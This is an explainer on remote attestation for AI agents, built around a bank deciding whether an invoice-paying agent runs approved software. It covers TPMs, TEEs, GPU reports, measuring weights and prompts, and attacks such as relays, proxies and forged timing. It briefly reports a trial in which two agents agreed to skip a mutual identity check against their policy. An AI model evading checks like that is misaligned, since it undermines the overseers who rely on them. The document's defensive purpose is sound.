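# Remote attestation of AI agent software: verifying the platform, the image and the freshness of the evidence

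## What remote attestation establishes, and who takes part

In remote attestation, one computer system gives another signed evidence of its hardware and software state. The receiver compares that evidence with expected values and decides whether to proceed. A network operator can use attestation to keep compromised devices off a network, and a manufacturer can use it to check a device before sending it the key to an encrypted file. A newer use is attesting AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out.

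A bank's payment service might receive a request over the internet for a payment credential from an agent that pays invoices for one of the bank's business customers. The credential is a short-lived token that lets its holder move money out of the customer's account. A software firm built the agent and deploys it on a machine rented from a cloud company. The bank previously reviewed and approved a version of the agent that checks the account number on every invoice against the customer's list of suppliers. It now has to decide whether the request comes from that version.

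The case is close to current practice. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit are piloting "know-your-agent" controls for transactions that agents make. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that existing fraud and identity controls were not designed for software customers, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

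### Why the agent's own signature settles nothing

The model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a language model responds. The agent runtime is the ordinary program around the model. It passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model outputs, and holds the keys. A container image is a package of program files, libraries and settings from which a machine starts a running copy, called a container. The runtime is usually distributed in such an image. The weights may be in the same image, in a separate file, or on another company's servers.

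The checking uses cryptography. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. To make a digital signature, the owner of a pair of keys signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly these bytes. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. The checker verifies it by following a certificate chain, in which a second certificate identifies the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root key that the checker already stores and trusts.

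If an agent uses its own private key to sign a statement such as "this is version 4.2 of the invoice agent", the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. If the software firm removes the account-number check, the altered runtime still holds the key and can sign the same statement, and the signature will pass. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes this point about signed logs of agents' actions. The signature shows that a key in the runtime's possession produced the record, but it doesn't show what the runtime was, because every field comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt.

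In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed the credentials that agents carry today and found that every current mechanism authenticates a token, certificate or container but does not check the agent's content, meaning its weights and system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). An "agent card", the file in which an operator advertises an agent's skills and address to other agents, offers even less assurance, because an operator can publish any card it likes.

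So the measurement has to come from somewhere the agent's software cannot reach. The usual reference is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It divides the machine into a target environment and an attesting environment. The attesting environment measures the target and signs the result, and the two need enough isolation from each other that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. In practice, the software is often measured in stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and the kernel can in turn hash an application such as the agent. Nothing on the machine measures the starting point of this chain, so somebody outside the machine has to vouch for it. This starting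 point is the root of trust, typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or a trusted execution environment (TEE), two kinds of hardware that can sign measurements.

The software firm's trick now fails because the altered image has a different hash, and the altered runtime can neither change the recorded hash nor read the key that signs it. Sokolov compares the earlier arrangement to a logbook that the crew writes, and this one to a flight recorder that a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

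Remote attestation is worth having only when the measurement passes from one party to another. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulated scheme for agents that work across organisations, compares an agent's model, tools and system-prompt hash with approved versions before the agent runs. This check uses no signature because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. The bank, however, needs signed evidence because it has no monitor of its own inside someone else's cloud.

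### The five roles

RFC 9334 is an informational document and defines no message format. Its main contribution is a set of names for the parties, which work on AI agents has adopted. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identity, treats the RFC's architecture as the standard framework for attesting an agent's runtime, weights and execution context together. The roles in the bank case are as follows.

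| Role | In the bank case | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The cloud machine that runs the agent | Evidence: signed claims about its own state |
| Verifier | A service that appraises the evidence, run by the bank or by a firm the bank trusts | The attestation result: a signed verdict |
| Relying party | The bank's payment service | The decision to release or withhold the credential |
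| Endorser | The maker of the processor or security chip | Endorsements, such as a certificate for the machine's signing key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever reviewed and approved the agent's image | Reference values: the hashes of approved software |

One organisation may take several roles, so a bank could run its own verifier. The architecture still separates the verifier from the relying party because evidence differs between hardware vendors, while a verifier can sign its results and issue them in one common format. The payment service then needs to trust only one party and read only one format.

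The split also lets the bank, as the relying party, apply its own policy to the attestation result. The result can be a simple yes or no, or it can include details. For example, if a result reports an approved image on firmware that is one release behind, the bank could accept it for a small invoice and refuse it for a large one.

The reference value provider is the easiest of the five to neglect, but the other four are close to useless without it. The bank can't interpret a hash until somebody tells it what was hashed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that when code is secret, an agent can prove that a particular program ran but can't use that proof alone to convince a verifier that the program has any desirable property. One remedy is to have an auditor examine the code and attach the findings to its hash. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing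 Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, likewise holds that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

The Trusted Computing Group also warns that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. The payment service has to treat every agent as unapproved, and withhold the credential, until a good result arrives.

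### Two routes for the evidence

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to connect the attester, the verifier and the relying party. They differ in who talks to whom.

In the passport model, the cloud machine sends its evidence to the verifier, which appraises it and returns a signed attestation result. The machine then presents the result to the bank with its payment request, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. The bank checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy to decide on the request. It does not need to contact the verifier while handling the request. The machine can keep the result and show it to other relying parties, such as a second bank or a supplier's billing system.

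In the background-check model, the cloud machine sends its evidence to the bank. The bank forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it, as an employer might send an applicant's details to an agency. The verifier returns its result to the bank and never communicates directly with the attester.

The passport model saves work for an agent that deals with many parties, since one appraisal can serve them all. But a result may be hours old when the bank sees it, and the machine may have changed since. A common format for results also matters more, because every relying party has to read them. With a background check, the payment has to wait for the verifier, and a verifier outage holds up the bank's own service. The bank also receives the evidence itself, which may reveal a good deal about how the software firm runs its systems, and the firm may object to this.

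For a single credential that can move money, the background check looks like the better fit because each request gets a new appraisal. If the bank runs the verifier on the same machine as the payment service, there is no extra network trip. Under RFC 9334, the choice depends on the use case, and the same agent may use one route with the bank and the other elsewhere.

### Four separate questions

Whichever route the evidence takes, a sound check has to answer four questions.

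1. Is the platform genuine? The verifier follows the certificate chain from the signature on the evidence up to a hardware maker that it trusts.
2. Is the image approved? The verifier compares the measured hash with the reference values.
3. Is the evidence current? The simplest proof is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier issues for the occasion and the machine includes in what it signs.
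4. Does the evidence describe the machine at the other end of this connection? The evidence has to contain something that belongs to the connection, such as the public key that protects it.

Accounts of attestation often include only three checks. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), for example, the relying party checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce. An attacker can pass all three with a relay attack, running the approved agent on a genuine machine and sending its evidence to the bank over a connection that ends at a different machine. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, distinguishes attesting the platform, which establishes what it is, from a separate binding, which "establishes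 that the client is talking to it".

The questions are independent, and a small experiment by Sokolov shows that attestation can succeed when only some of them have been checked. He had a TPM sign measurements that included a stand-in for the agent's model. When he changed the model's measurement, the signature stayed valid but the comparison with the reference values failed. When he replayed an old signed statement against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. With a good state and a fresh nonce, the verdict was "Attested", even though the TPM was a software emulator on a developer's workstation. The emulator passed because his simplified verifier did not check endorsements, so it never tested whether the platform was genuine. Sokolov acknowledges this and claims only to have shown that the protocol works.

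*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an attested guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, on a real cloud service. The measurement failed to match in all ten trials that changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the signature check failed in all hundred trials that altered a random byte of the signed document. Hashes and signatures are meant to detect such changes, so the tests confirm that the parts were connected correctly. They provide little evidence about security against a capable attacker, who would go after the keys or the list of approved hashes.

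Even if all four answers are good, the bank must separately check that the agent has authority over this customer's account, because an approved agent on a genuine machine may have none. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company may want to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make.

### Who might be cheating

How much the bank can rely on the answers depends on whom it suspects. An outsider on the network is the easiest attacker to deal with. They can read, alter or misdirect evidence in transit, but altering it invalidates the signature, and a copy presented later will contain an old nonce and be rejected.

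The cloud operator is harder to defend against. Spina and colleagues assume a malicious insider there who controls the host operating system, the network, the disks and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Because the agent depends on all of these, measurements taken by software alone cannot be trusted against this adversary. Hardware isolation prevents the operator from reading or changing most of what the agent is running. It cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off, but the bank can accept that risk because an agent that is down cannot misuse a credential. Physical tampering with the chip is more troubling. The MITRE draft relies on the cloud company's own security controls to prevent it, which offers little protection if the cloud company is the suspected attacker. The draft also lists other tenants of the same physical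 machine, who may try to spy on the agent through side effects of the shared hardware.

The deployer, here the software firm, chooses the image, holds the administrator's passwords and has a commercial interest in looking compliant. Jin and colleagues design for a developer who skips or alters a safety check through malice or negligence. In cloud security, the hardware usually protects the deployer's secrets from the cloud company, but here the bank also needs evidence it can rely on without trusting the deployer. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, a draft by Google engineers, treat both the operator of a service and the provider who develops and deploys it as untrusted. They note that a TEE may have to prevent even the code's own maintainer from modifying it. For the bank, this means the software firm must not be able to extract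 the signing key or decide which hashes count as approved.

A design can protect against one of these parties but not another. The system that Jin and colleagues built relies on Amazon's cloud to measure the code correctly and guard the keys, so it constrains a dishonest developer but not a dishonest Amazon. That is acceptable to a bank that worries only about the software firm. If the bank also worries about the cloud company, it will want endorsements from an independent hardware maker, because two separate companies are less likely to collude. But cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, as the Trusted Computing Group observes, so the endorser and the operator may be the same company.

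## Choosing what vouches for the agent: software alone, a TPM or a trusted execution environment

The bank's evidence can come from ordinary software on the agent's machine, from a TPM that records what the machine loads as it starts, or from a trusted execution environment (TEE) that measures the agent and shields it from the machine's operator. Software alone costs the least to set up, and a TEE usually costs the most. The options also differ in whom the bank must trust, which matters more than cost when the credential can move money.

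### Software that checks itself

Hash checks provide somewhat better evidence than a log the agent signs itself. In the software package released with *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, an organisation writes the approved model, tools and system-prompt hash into its agent's identity token. Every request then carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

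In the accompanying simulation, swapping in a different model succeeded in every trial without such a check and in none with it. The replacement did its job normally, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. An attack that edited the system prompt always failed with the check. Without it, the attack failed in only 27% of trials, when the model refused to comply.

But the agent's own host produces the report, so the scheme can detect changes on an honest host but not false reports from a compromised one. Within one organisation, checks like these are an easy way to catch accidents and unauthorised changes. They don't protect the bank from the software firm, which controls the host.

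### Inferring integrity from response time

Some researchers have tried to get trustworthy answers from an untrusted machine without special hardware, by timing its responses. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes an early example called SWATT, a 2004 scheme for small embedded devices. The verifier sends a random challenge, which the device uses to pick memory locations and compute a checksum, a short summary value, over their contents. Malware that has altered the memory can still get the right checksum if it keeps a clean copy elsewhere and redirects reads to it. Because the redirection takes extra instructions, the verifier rejects even a correct answer if it arrives late.

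Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, applied the idea to a PC processor in 2005. Their protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier notes the time and sends the machine a nonce.
2. A small program on the machine, the verification function, computes a checksum over its own instructions, using the nonce as an input, and returns the result.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy of the function, and checks both the value and the time taken.
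4. If both are right, the verifier treats the function as intact. The function then hashes the program that the verifier wants to check, sends the hash and starts the program.

The scheme checks the machine's state at the time of the request, whereas a TPM reports what the machine loaded earlier. The scheme's owners can also replace a broken hash function with a software update. This was an advantage in 2005, when TPMs depended on SHA-1, a hash function in which researchers had already found weaknesses. It matters less now that TPMs support newer hash functions.

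The assumptions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. The verifier has to know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay. The machine must have a single processor running at its normal speed. It must also get no help from other computers, because an attacker could use a proxy attack, passing the challenge to a faster computer that works out the right answer in time. Seshadri and colleagues suggested preventing this by running a cable from the verifier straight to the machine. They also had no proof that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and a faster version would give an attacker time to forge the answer.

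*Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post from the month Pioneer appeared, argued that a hypervisor could defeat the scheme and cited VMware's existing product as proof. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented two general attacks on SWATT and similar schemes. One used a rootkit (malware that hides itself) built from fragments of the device's own legitimate code. The other compressed the legitimate code to make room in memory for malicious code.

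The best evidence for timing comes from Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*. They tested a system similar to Pioneer on 31 identical office PCs. The checksum reads its own code millions of times, so even one extra instruction per read adds up. Their verifier detected forgeries across ten network links, although forging an answer took only 1.7% longer on average. They considered the compression attack detectable by its timing, and cited work suggesting that malicious hypervisors would cause delays too. However, their system did not yet handle attackers who use hardware virtualisation. An outside tester also beat it with a simpler form of the code-fragment attack, so they changed the checksum.

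Kovah and colleagues concluded that timing can make software measurements as trustworthy as those from hardware. That may hold on a company network where the verifier's owner also owns every machine, but it doesn't hold for the bank, which is checking a virtual machine of uncertain specification over the internet, in a data centre full of faster computers that could help compute the answer. Software schemes also use no keys, according to the review, so nothing in the answer identifies the machine that computed it.

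Work on timing continues, for example in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025). In *SAGE* (2022), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues extended the timing approach to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, and built a working version for Nvidia's A100. Their verifier must run on the same machine as the GPU, where messages take about 500 nanoseconds, and must know the GPU's exact configuration. To make the verifier trustworthy on an untrusted machine, they ran it inside an Intel TEE, which again requires special hardware.

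### TPM: a record that software cannot rewrite

A TPM is a separate security component with its own keys. It stores measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), and software can't write a value of its choice into the ones that record the boot. Software can only *extend* a register, which means handing the TPM a measurement and having it calculate

new register = hash(old register followed by measurement)

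These registers start from a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine starts.

A toy example with three-digit numbers shows the effect. Suppose the TPM, instead of using a real hash, multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The bank's approved machine loads three components.

| Component | Measurement | Calculation | New register |
|---|---|---|---|
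| Bootloader | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 085 | 7 × 412 + 85 = 2,969 | 969 |
| Agent | 630 | 7 × 969 + 630 = 7,413 | 413 |

The register's value depends on the order of the measurements. If the agent's measurement came before the kernel's, the same three numbers would take the register from 412 to 514 and then to 683.

Suppose the software firm installs an altered agent whose measurement is 258. The kernel measures the agent before starting it, so the register already holds 041 when the altered code begins to run. That code can't set the register back to 413 directly; it can only extend it again. Under the toy rule, extending with 126 would restore the old value, because 7 × 41 + 126 = 413. A real TPM uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which makes such a value impractical to find. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the kernel then measures the altered agent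 again.

The bank can't tell from the final register value which components produced it. The machine therefore keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists each component and its hash in order. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF document by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay about routers and similar equipment, describes how a verifier uses the log with the register values. The verifier requests a quote, in which the TPM signs the register values and a nonce from the verifier. After checking the signature and the nonce, the verifier replays the log. It starts from the register's initial value, extends it with each hash in the log, and compares the result with the signed register value. If they match, the log is accurate, and the verifier can compare each entry with the reference values.

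The log needs no separate protection. If the firm changes an entry from 258, which the kernel recorded, to 630, replaying the log gives 413, but the quote contains 041, so the verifier rejects the evidence.

Real machines spread their measurements over several registers, so that an update to one class of software leaves the other registers unchanged. By convention, PCR 0 covers the boot firmware, PCR 4 covers the operating system loader, and PCR 10 covers the measurements that the operating system makes. A single register may combine thousands of measurements.

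The TPM records what the machine loads but does not block any of it. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026), an engineer's account of the technique, contrasts this with secure boot, in which the machine won't start components that lack an accepted signature. A malicious driver with a valid signature gets through secure boot but still changes the TPM's measurements. With a TPM, any refusal comes later, when the bank acts on the quote.

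Wisehart also explains that the TPM signs quotes with an attestation key that can sign nothing else, so software on the machine can't use it to sign invented register values. A separate endorsement key, which comes with a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer, can decrypt but not sign. To check that both keys belong to the same TPM, the verifier encrypts a secret so that only a TPM holding both will release it, and checks that the secret comes back.

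The bank has to trust the TPM's maker and the code that takes the first measurement, since the rest of the chain depends on that measurement. It also has to trust every approved component to measure the next one properly.

A TPM quote describes only what the machine loaded, and Wisehart leaves attacks after boot to other security software. A TPM also doesn't isolate the agent's memory, so a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor can let the approved agent start, wait for the quote, and then read the agent's keys or change its code.

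A rented virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. If that program runs in the cloud company's own hypervisor, the bank has to trust the cloud company for every register value. Fedorkow and colleagues leave virtual machines out of their procedure because the hypervisor would need its own chain of trust. So a TPM suits a bank that suspects the software firm but trusts the cloud company.

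### TEEs: measurement with isolation

In a TEE, the processor prevents the operator from reading data by encrypting it before storing it in memory and decrypting it only for use, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The hardware also measures the contents of the isolated area before it starts, and can issue a signed report containing the measurement.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of a single program, called an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, so the bank has to trust relatively little code. But an enclave can't use the operating system's services directly, and a typical agent depends on them constantly, so the firm may have to do a lot of work to make the agent run in one.

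The newer designs, which include AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), isolate a whole virtual machine. The firm can run its usual operating system and container inside this confidential virtual machine. The cloud company's hypervisor still starts and stops it but cannot read its memory. But the bank has to trust much more code, because the operating system inside the boundary can reach the agent's keys. If the approved image lets the firm's own administrators log in, the hardware won't stop them from changing the agent.

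| Technology | What it isolates | What the hardware measures at launch | Where later measurements go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The enclave's initial code and data | No register for them |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory | A virtual TPM, if the image includes one |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory, in a register named MRTD | Four registers that software can extend, RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
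| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm terms a realm | The realm's initial contents | Registers that software can extend |

Each kind of report also has a 64-byte field, called "report data" in SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX and the "challenge" in Arm CCA, for data that software inside the TEE supplies. The software passes in a value, such as a hash of the bank's nonce and the agent's public key, and the hardware signs it along with the measurements. The hardware doesn't check what the value means, so its signature shows only that software inside this TEE supplied it.

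The launch measurement may cover much less than the bank expects. A confidential virtual machine often starts with only its firmware in memory and loads the kernel, the container and the agent afterwards. If the bank checks only the launch measurement, two machines running different agents can look identical. Code inside the TEE therefore has to measure each later component before running it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system in which the hardware measures a small program, the trusted monitor, as part of the virtual machine's initial state. This measurement appears in the signed report. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the kernel. As each component loads, the system hashes it, extends the hash into a virtual TPM and compares it with reference values stored in the monitor. A mismatch stops the boot. Omega later measures the agent's code, its model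 and any adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour). To save time, it hashes only new components.

Omega's virtual TPM works like the cloud company's from the outside, but it runs inside the boundary that the processor has measured and isolated, so the bank can trace its register values back to the processor maker's signature. When a firm offers evidence from a virtual TPM, the bank needs to ask where it runs and what measured it.

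### Who stands between the hardware and the bank

With a TEE, the bank relies less on the cloud company and more on the processor's maker. Sokolov observes that hardware attestation shifts trust without removing the need for it. Researchers have also broken TEEs, and how far the bank can trust the signature depends on the processor and firmware version.

Other companies may be involved in checking the report, and Spina and colleagues classify the arrangements by whom the relying party ends up trusting.

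- **Type A, silicon-rooted:** The certificate chain runs straight to the hardware maker's public root key. The bank trusts the hardware maker's keys and no running service.
- **Type B, provider-mediated:** The cloud company checks part of the evidence and typically returns a signed token. The bank also trusts the cloud company.
- **Type C, vendor-service-mediated:** The hardware maker runs a service that does the checking. The bank trusts it to run that service honestly as well as to make sound chips.

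The MITRE draft does not rank these types because the right one depends on the threat. But for a bank that suspects the cloud company, type B defeats the purpose of a TEE because, even if the processor kept the operator out of the agent's memory, the bank would have to rely on the operator's word that it did.

Cohere, which sells access to language models, mixes the types in a live service that lets customers check its servers before sending them data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that, for servers with AMD processors, a program on the customer's machine checks the processor's evidence against AMD's certificates, which is type A. For servers with Intel processors, a service that Intel runs checks the evidence and issues a token, which is type C. On the AMD servers, Nvidia's service compares the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's signed reference values, so the same server combines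 types A and C.

### When the agent hosts its own model

If the invoice agent runs its own model, much of the sensitive work happens on a GPU, which the processor's TEE does not automatically cover. A report about the processor alone could be valid even while the agent sends prompts and weights to an unprotected GPU, where the operator could read them or tamper with the results. Tampered results could then cause an approved runtime to pay the wrong invoice.

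Some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's H100 and H200, have a confidential-computing mode and can attest to it in a report. According to Spina and colleagues, the report gives the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether the confidential mode is on. The report carries the GPU maker's signature, which is independent of the processor maker's.

The bank needs the processor's evidence for the software and the GPU's evidence for the hardware that runs the model. The GPU's report can't replace the processor's because it doesn't identify the agent's program, its system prompt or the weights the program has loaded.

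The verifier also needs to know that the processor and GPU reports belong together, because an operator could otherwise combine reports from two different machines. The MITRE draft proposes deriving the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's challenge and a hash of the public key that protects the connection. The verifier can then recalculate the GPU's nonce and reject a report made for a different session, but the approved software on the processor side still has to request the GPU report from the device it is using.

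A machine with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and if one fails, the whole machine fails attestation. The draft presents this part as guidance because the methods differ between vendors and are still changing. It also warns that frequent checks on many GPUs may strain a deployment.

### Choosing for the payment credential

For the bank, the options compare as follows.

| Source of evidence | What the bank can learn | Whom it has to trust |
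|---|---|---|
| The agent's own hash checks | What the agent's host reports about itself | The software firm and the cloud company |
| Response time | That known code ran on known hardware, if nobody helped | Whoever controls the hardware and the network |
| Physical TPM | What the machine loaded | The TPM's maker, the first boot code and the cloud company |
| Virtual TPM in the cloud company's hypervisor | What the virtual machine loaded, according to the cloud company | The cloud company |
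| Processor TEE, with measurements down to the agent | What the isolated machine loaded, with its memory hidden from the operator | The processor's maker and all the code inside the TEE |
| Processor and GPU TEEs together | The same, with protection for the model's computation | Both chip makers and all the code inside the TEE |

A confidential virtual machine looks like the best fit for the invoice agent, provided that the measurements cover the agent itself and the approved image gives the software firm no way to log in. An enclave would leave the bank with less code to trust, but few firms will want to rebuild an agent to run in one. If the bank already relies on the cloud company for its own systems, a virtual TPM may be good enough and cheaper. If the agent hosts its own model, the bank should ask for GPU evidence as well.

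Many agents don't host a model. Their runtime sends each prompt to another company over the internet and carries out whatever action comes back. Evidence from the agent's machine then covers the runtime, and perhaps the name of the model it requests, but not the computer that runs the model. The model company could switch to a cheaper model, or an intruder there could alter the replies, without changing the agent's measurements.

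The model's host needs its own attestation, which Cohere offers. The checking program on the customer's side refuses to connect unless the server's evidence matches an approved policy, and it encrypts each request with a key that only the attested server can use. But the agent is the relying party in this exchange, and the bank never sees the evidence. One solution is to build the checking program into the agent's approved image. The agent's own evidence then shows the bank that its runtime refuses unapproved model servers.

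This works only if the bank knows who can change the policy. On the AMD route, Cohere's checking program downloads new policies and installs any with a valid signature from the publisher. The list of acceptable servers can therefore change while the agent's image, and its hash, stay the same. The bank would have to trust the publisher or insist on a fixed policy inside the image. Or the runtime could forward the attestation certificate that Cohere attaches to every response to the bank, which could check it directly.

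If the model company offers no attestation, the bank has fewer options. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a method for checking that a particular model produced a particular output, which attesting the agent's machine can't show. Without such a method, the bank should treat the model's replies as untrusted input and rely on rules that the measured runtime enforces. If the account-number check is ordinary code in the runtime, it will block a payment to an unlisted account whichever model proposed it.

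## Deciding which parts of the agent to measure

The signature on an attestation report covers only what the machine measured. The software firm could change the invoice agent's behaviour without changing its program, by editing the system prompt or switching the agent to another supplier list. The bank therefore needs to list everything that determines what the agent does and decide how to cover each item.

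### An inventory of the agent

The hardware can measure a component at launch, before the virtual machine starts. Code that the hardware has already measured can hash a component at load, just before using it. If a component changes too often to have a reference value, or sits on someone else's server, measured code can only constrain it, for example by limiting which addresses the agent may contact.

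| Component | What a changed copy could do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | Start an altered kernel and record the approved one | Measure at launch |
| Kernel | Read the agent's keys or change its code in memory | Measure at load, or at launch if the measured firmware contains the kernel's expected hash |
| Container image | Replace any library or settings file the agent uses | Measure at load |
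| Agent runtime | Skip the account-number check | Measure at load, usually as part of the container image |
| Model weights | Misread invoices or choose different actions | Measure at load |
| Adapters | The same, from a much smaller file | Measure at load |
| System prompt | Tell the model to treat every invoice as approved | Measure at load |
| Tool definitions | Send a payment through a different service | Measure at load if fixed at start-up, otherwise constrain |
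| Guardrail settings | Switch off a filter | Measure at load |
| Retrieval sources | Supply a false account number | Constrain |
| Memory | Carry a false fact from one invoice to the next | Constrain |

Retrieval sources are the databases and documents the agent consults, such as the customer's list of suppliers. Memory is what the agent saves from one task to use in a later one.

A scheme can easily cover one end of this table and miss the other. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the model, the tools and the system prompt but leaves out program files, containers and the host. A bank that checks only a virtual machine's launch measurement misses the model, the tools and the system prompt.

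Constraints work only if ordinary code enforces them. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a trial in which two agents agreed to skip one direction of a mutual identity check, against their stated policy. The researchers who ran it thought that the language models had treated the policy as negotiable. So the runtime has to block the invoice agent from connecting to any database it isn't supposed to use, because an instruction in the system prompt isn't enough.

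### MITRE's layers and AI controls

Spina and colleagues group the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware, its firmware and the boot chain. The image layer covers the software loaded onto the platform, including the kernel, the container images and the model's files. The runtime layer covers the agent's behaviour as it runs, through repeated checks. Any failure in the platform or image layer withdraws trust at once, while a failure in the runtime layer may only raise an alert.

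For the image layer, the operator and the platform vendor list the components that should be present. The list doesn't have to include every byte on the machine, but no undeclared program may load. On Linux, the draft relies on the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel feature that hashes programs, libraries and kernel modules as they load and records the hashes in a log.

Developers write many agents in interpreted languages such as Python, which weaken this check. The kernel measures the Python interpreter as a program, but the interpreter may then read the agent's scripts as data. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss dynamically loaded scripts and code that the agent generates as it runs, and they suggest also monitoring the process's behaviour. For a payment agent, it seems simpler to put every script in the container image, make the image read-only and block the runtime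 from downloading code. Nobody can approve a hash in advance for code that the agent's model writes, so if the agent has to run such code, it should run it in a sandbox that can't reach the credential.

The draft adds seven controls for AI workloads. Four belong to the image layer:

- **Weights:** The machine checks their integrity as it decrypts them.
- **Provenance:** The model's publisher signs a list of the model's files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
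- **Retrieval sources:** A signed list gives the addresses of approved databases and the hashes of approved document collections.
- **Guardrail settings:** The machine hashes these files at load. The draft includes system prompts, filter rules and safety policies in this category.

The other three controls belong to the runtime layer. They monitor the model's process for unexpected activity, compare its database connections with the signed list, and accept warnings from outside tools that the model's outputs are drifting.

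Spina and colleagues recommend keeping guardrail settings in separate files. If the settings are in the program's source code, the container's hash still covers them, but the verifier can't tell a loosened filter from a routine bug fix.

The control for retrieval sources verifies where data comes from but not whether it is correct. Anyone who can edit the customer's supplier list can redirect a payment without changing a measured component. The bank can reduce this risk by having the customer sign the list and requiring the runtime to check the signature.

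None of the seven controls names adapters, tool definitions or memory, so the bank has to add them. Adapters are small enough to hash. For tools, *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests fixing the set at start-up and including it in the initial measurement, so that one report identifies both the runtime and the tools it can use. This is still a proposal, and there is no deployed solution for tools that an agent loads while running.

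The same paper warns that tools which are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can leak documents. The reviewer therefore has to approve the tools as a set. Even then, if a tool runs on another company's server, the measured definition fixes only its name, address and description, and the company can change the code behind that address at any time.

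### Checking very large model files

Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues judge that hashing them at boot would cause an unacceptable delay. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports that attesting a model took 15.6 seconds in tests of Omega. If this was the eight-billion-parameter model from the paper's other tests, which takes up roughly 8 gigabytes, 100 gigabytes would take about three minutes at the same rate, too long for an agent that starts on demand.

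The MITRE draft instead uses authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with an integrity check.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a secret key. The encryption also produces a tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every byte of the file.
2. The machine sends its attestation evidence to a key management service, which releases the key only if the evidence passes.
3. The machine decrypts the weights and recalculates the tag. If anyone has altered the file, the tags differ and the machine rejects it.

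The machine has to read and decrypt the weights anyway, so the check needs no separate pass over the file.

Spina and colleagues describe the assurance as equivalent to that of hashing. That is reasonable if the suspected attacker is the cloud company, which doesn't have the key. But the tag shows only that somebody with the key encrypted the file. If the software firm has the key, it can encrypt a different model or bring back a withdrawn version, and the check will pass.

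The draft also recommends recording a digest of the weights as evidence, which a bank needs if it distrusts the firm. The digest has to be a cryptographic hash, because with common schemes such as AES-GCM, someone who knows the key can construct a second file with the same authentication tag. Alternatively, an independent auditor could encrypt each version of the approved weights under a new key and never give it to the firm. The tag would then be enough, and the machine wouldn't have to compute the slow hash.

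### Omega: one identity for many components

A model provider supplies an agent's weights, an application developer supplies its code and adapters, and other companies supply its tools. An ordinary report on a confidential virtual machine treats the image as a single block, which makes it hard to tell whose component has changed. Omega addresses this by hashing the components separately and combining the results, which the paper calls differential attestation.

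Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses privilege levels in AMD's hardware to separate them from the software that supervises them. The trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The platform software and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests, share the middle level. Agents and models run at the lowest level.

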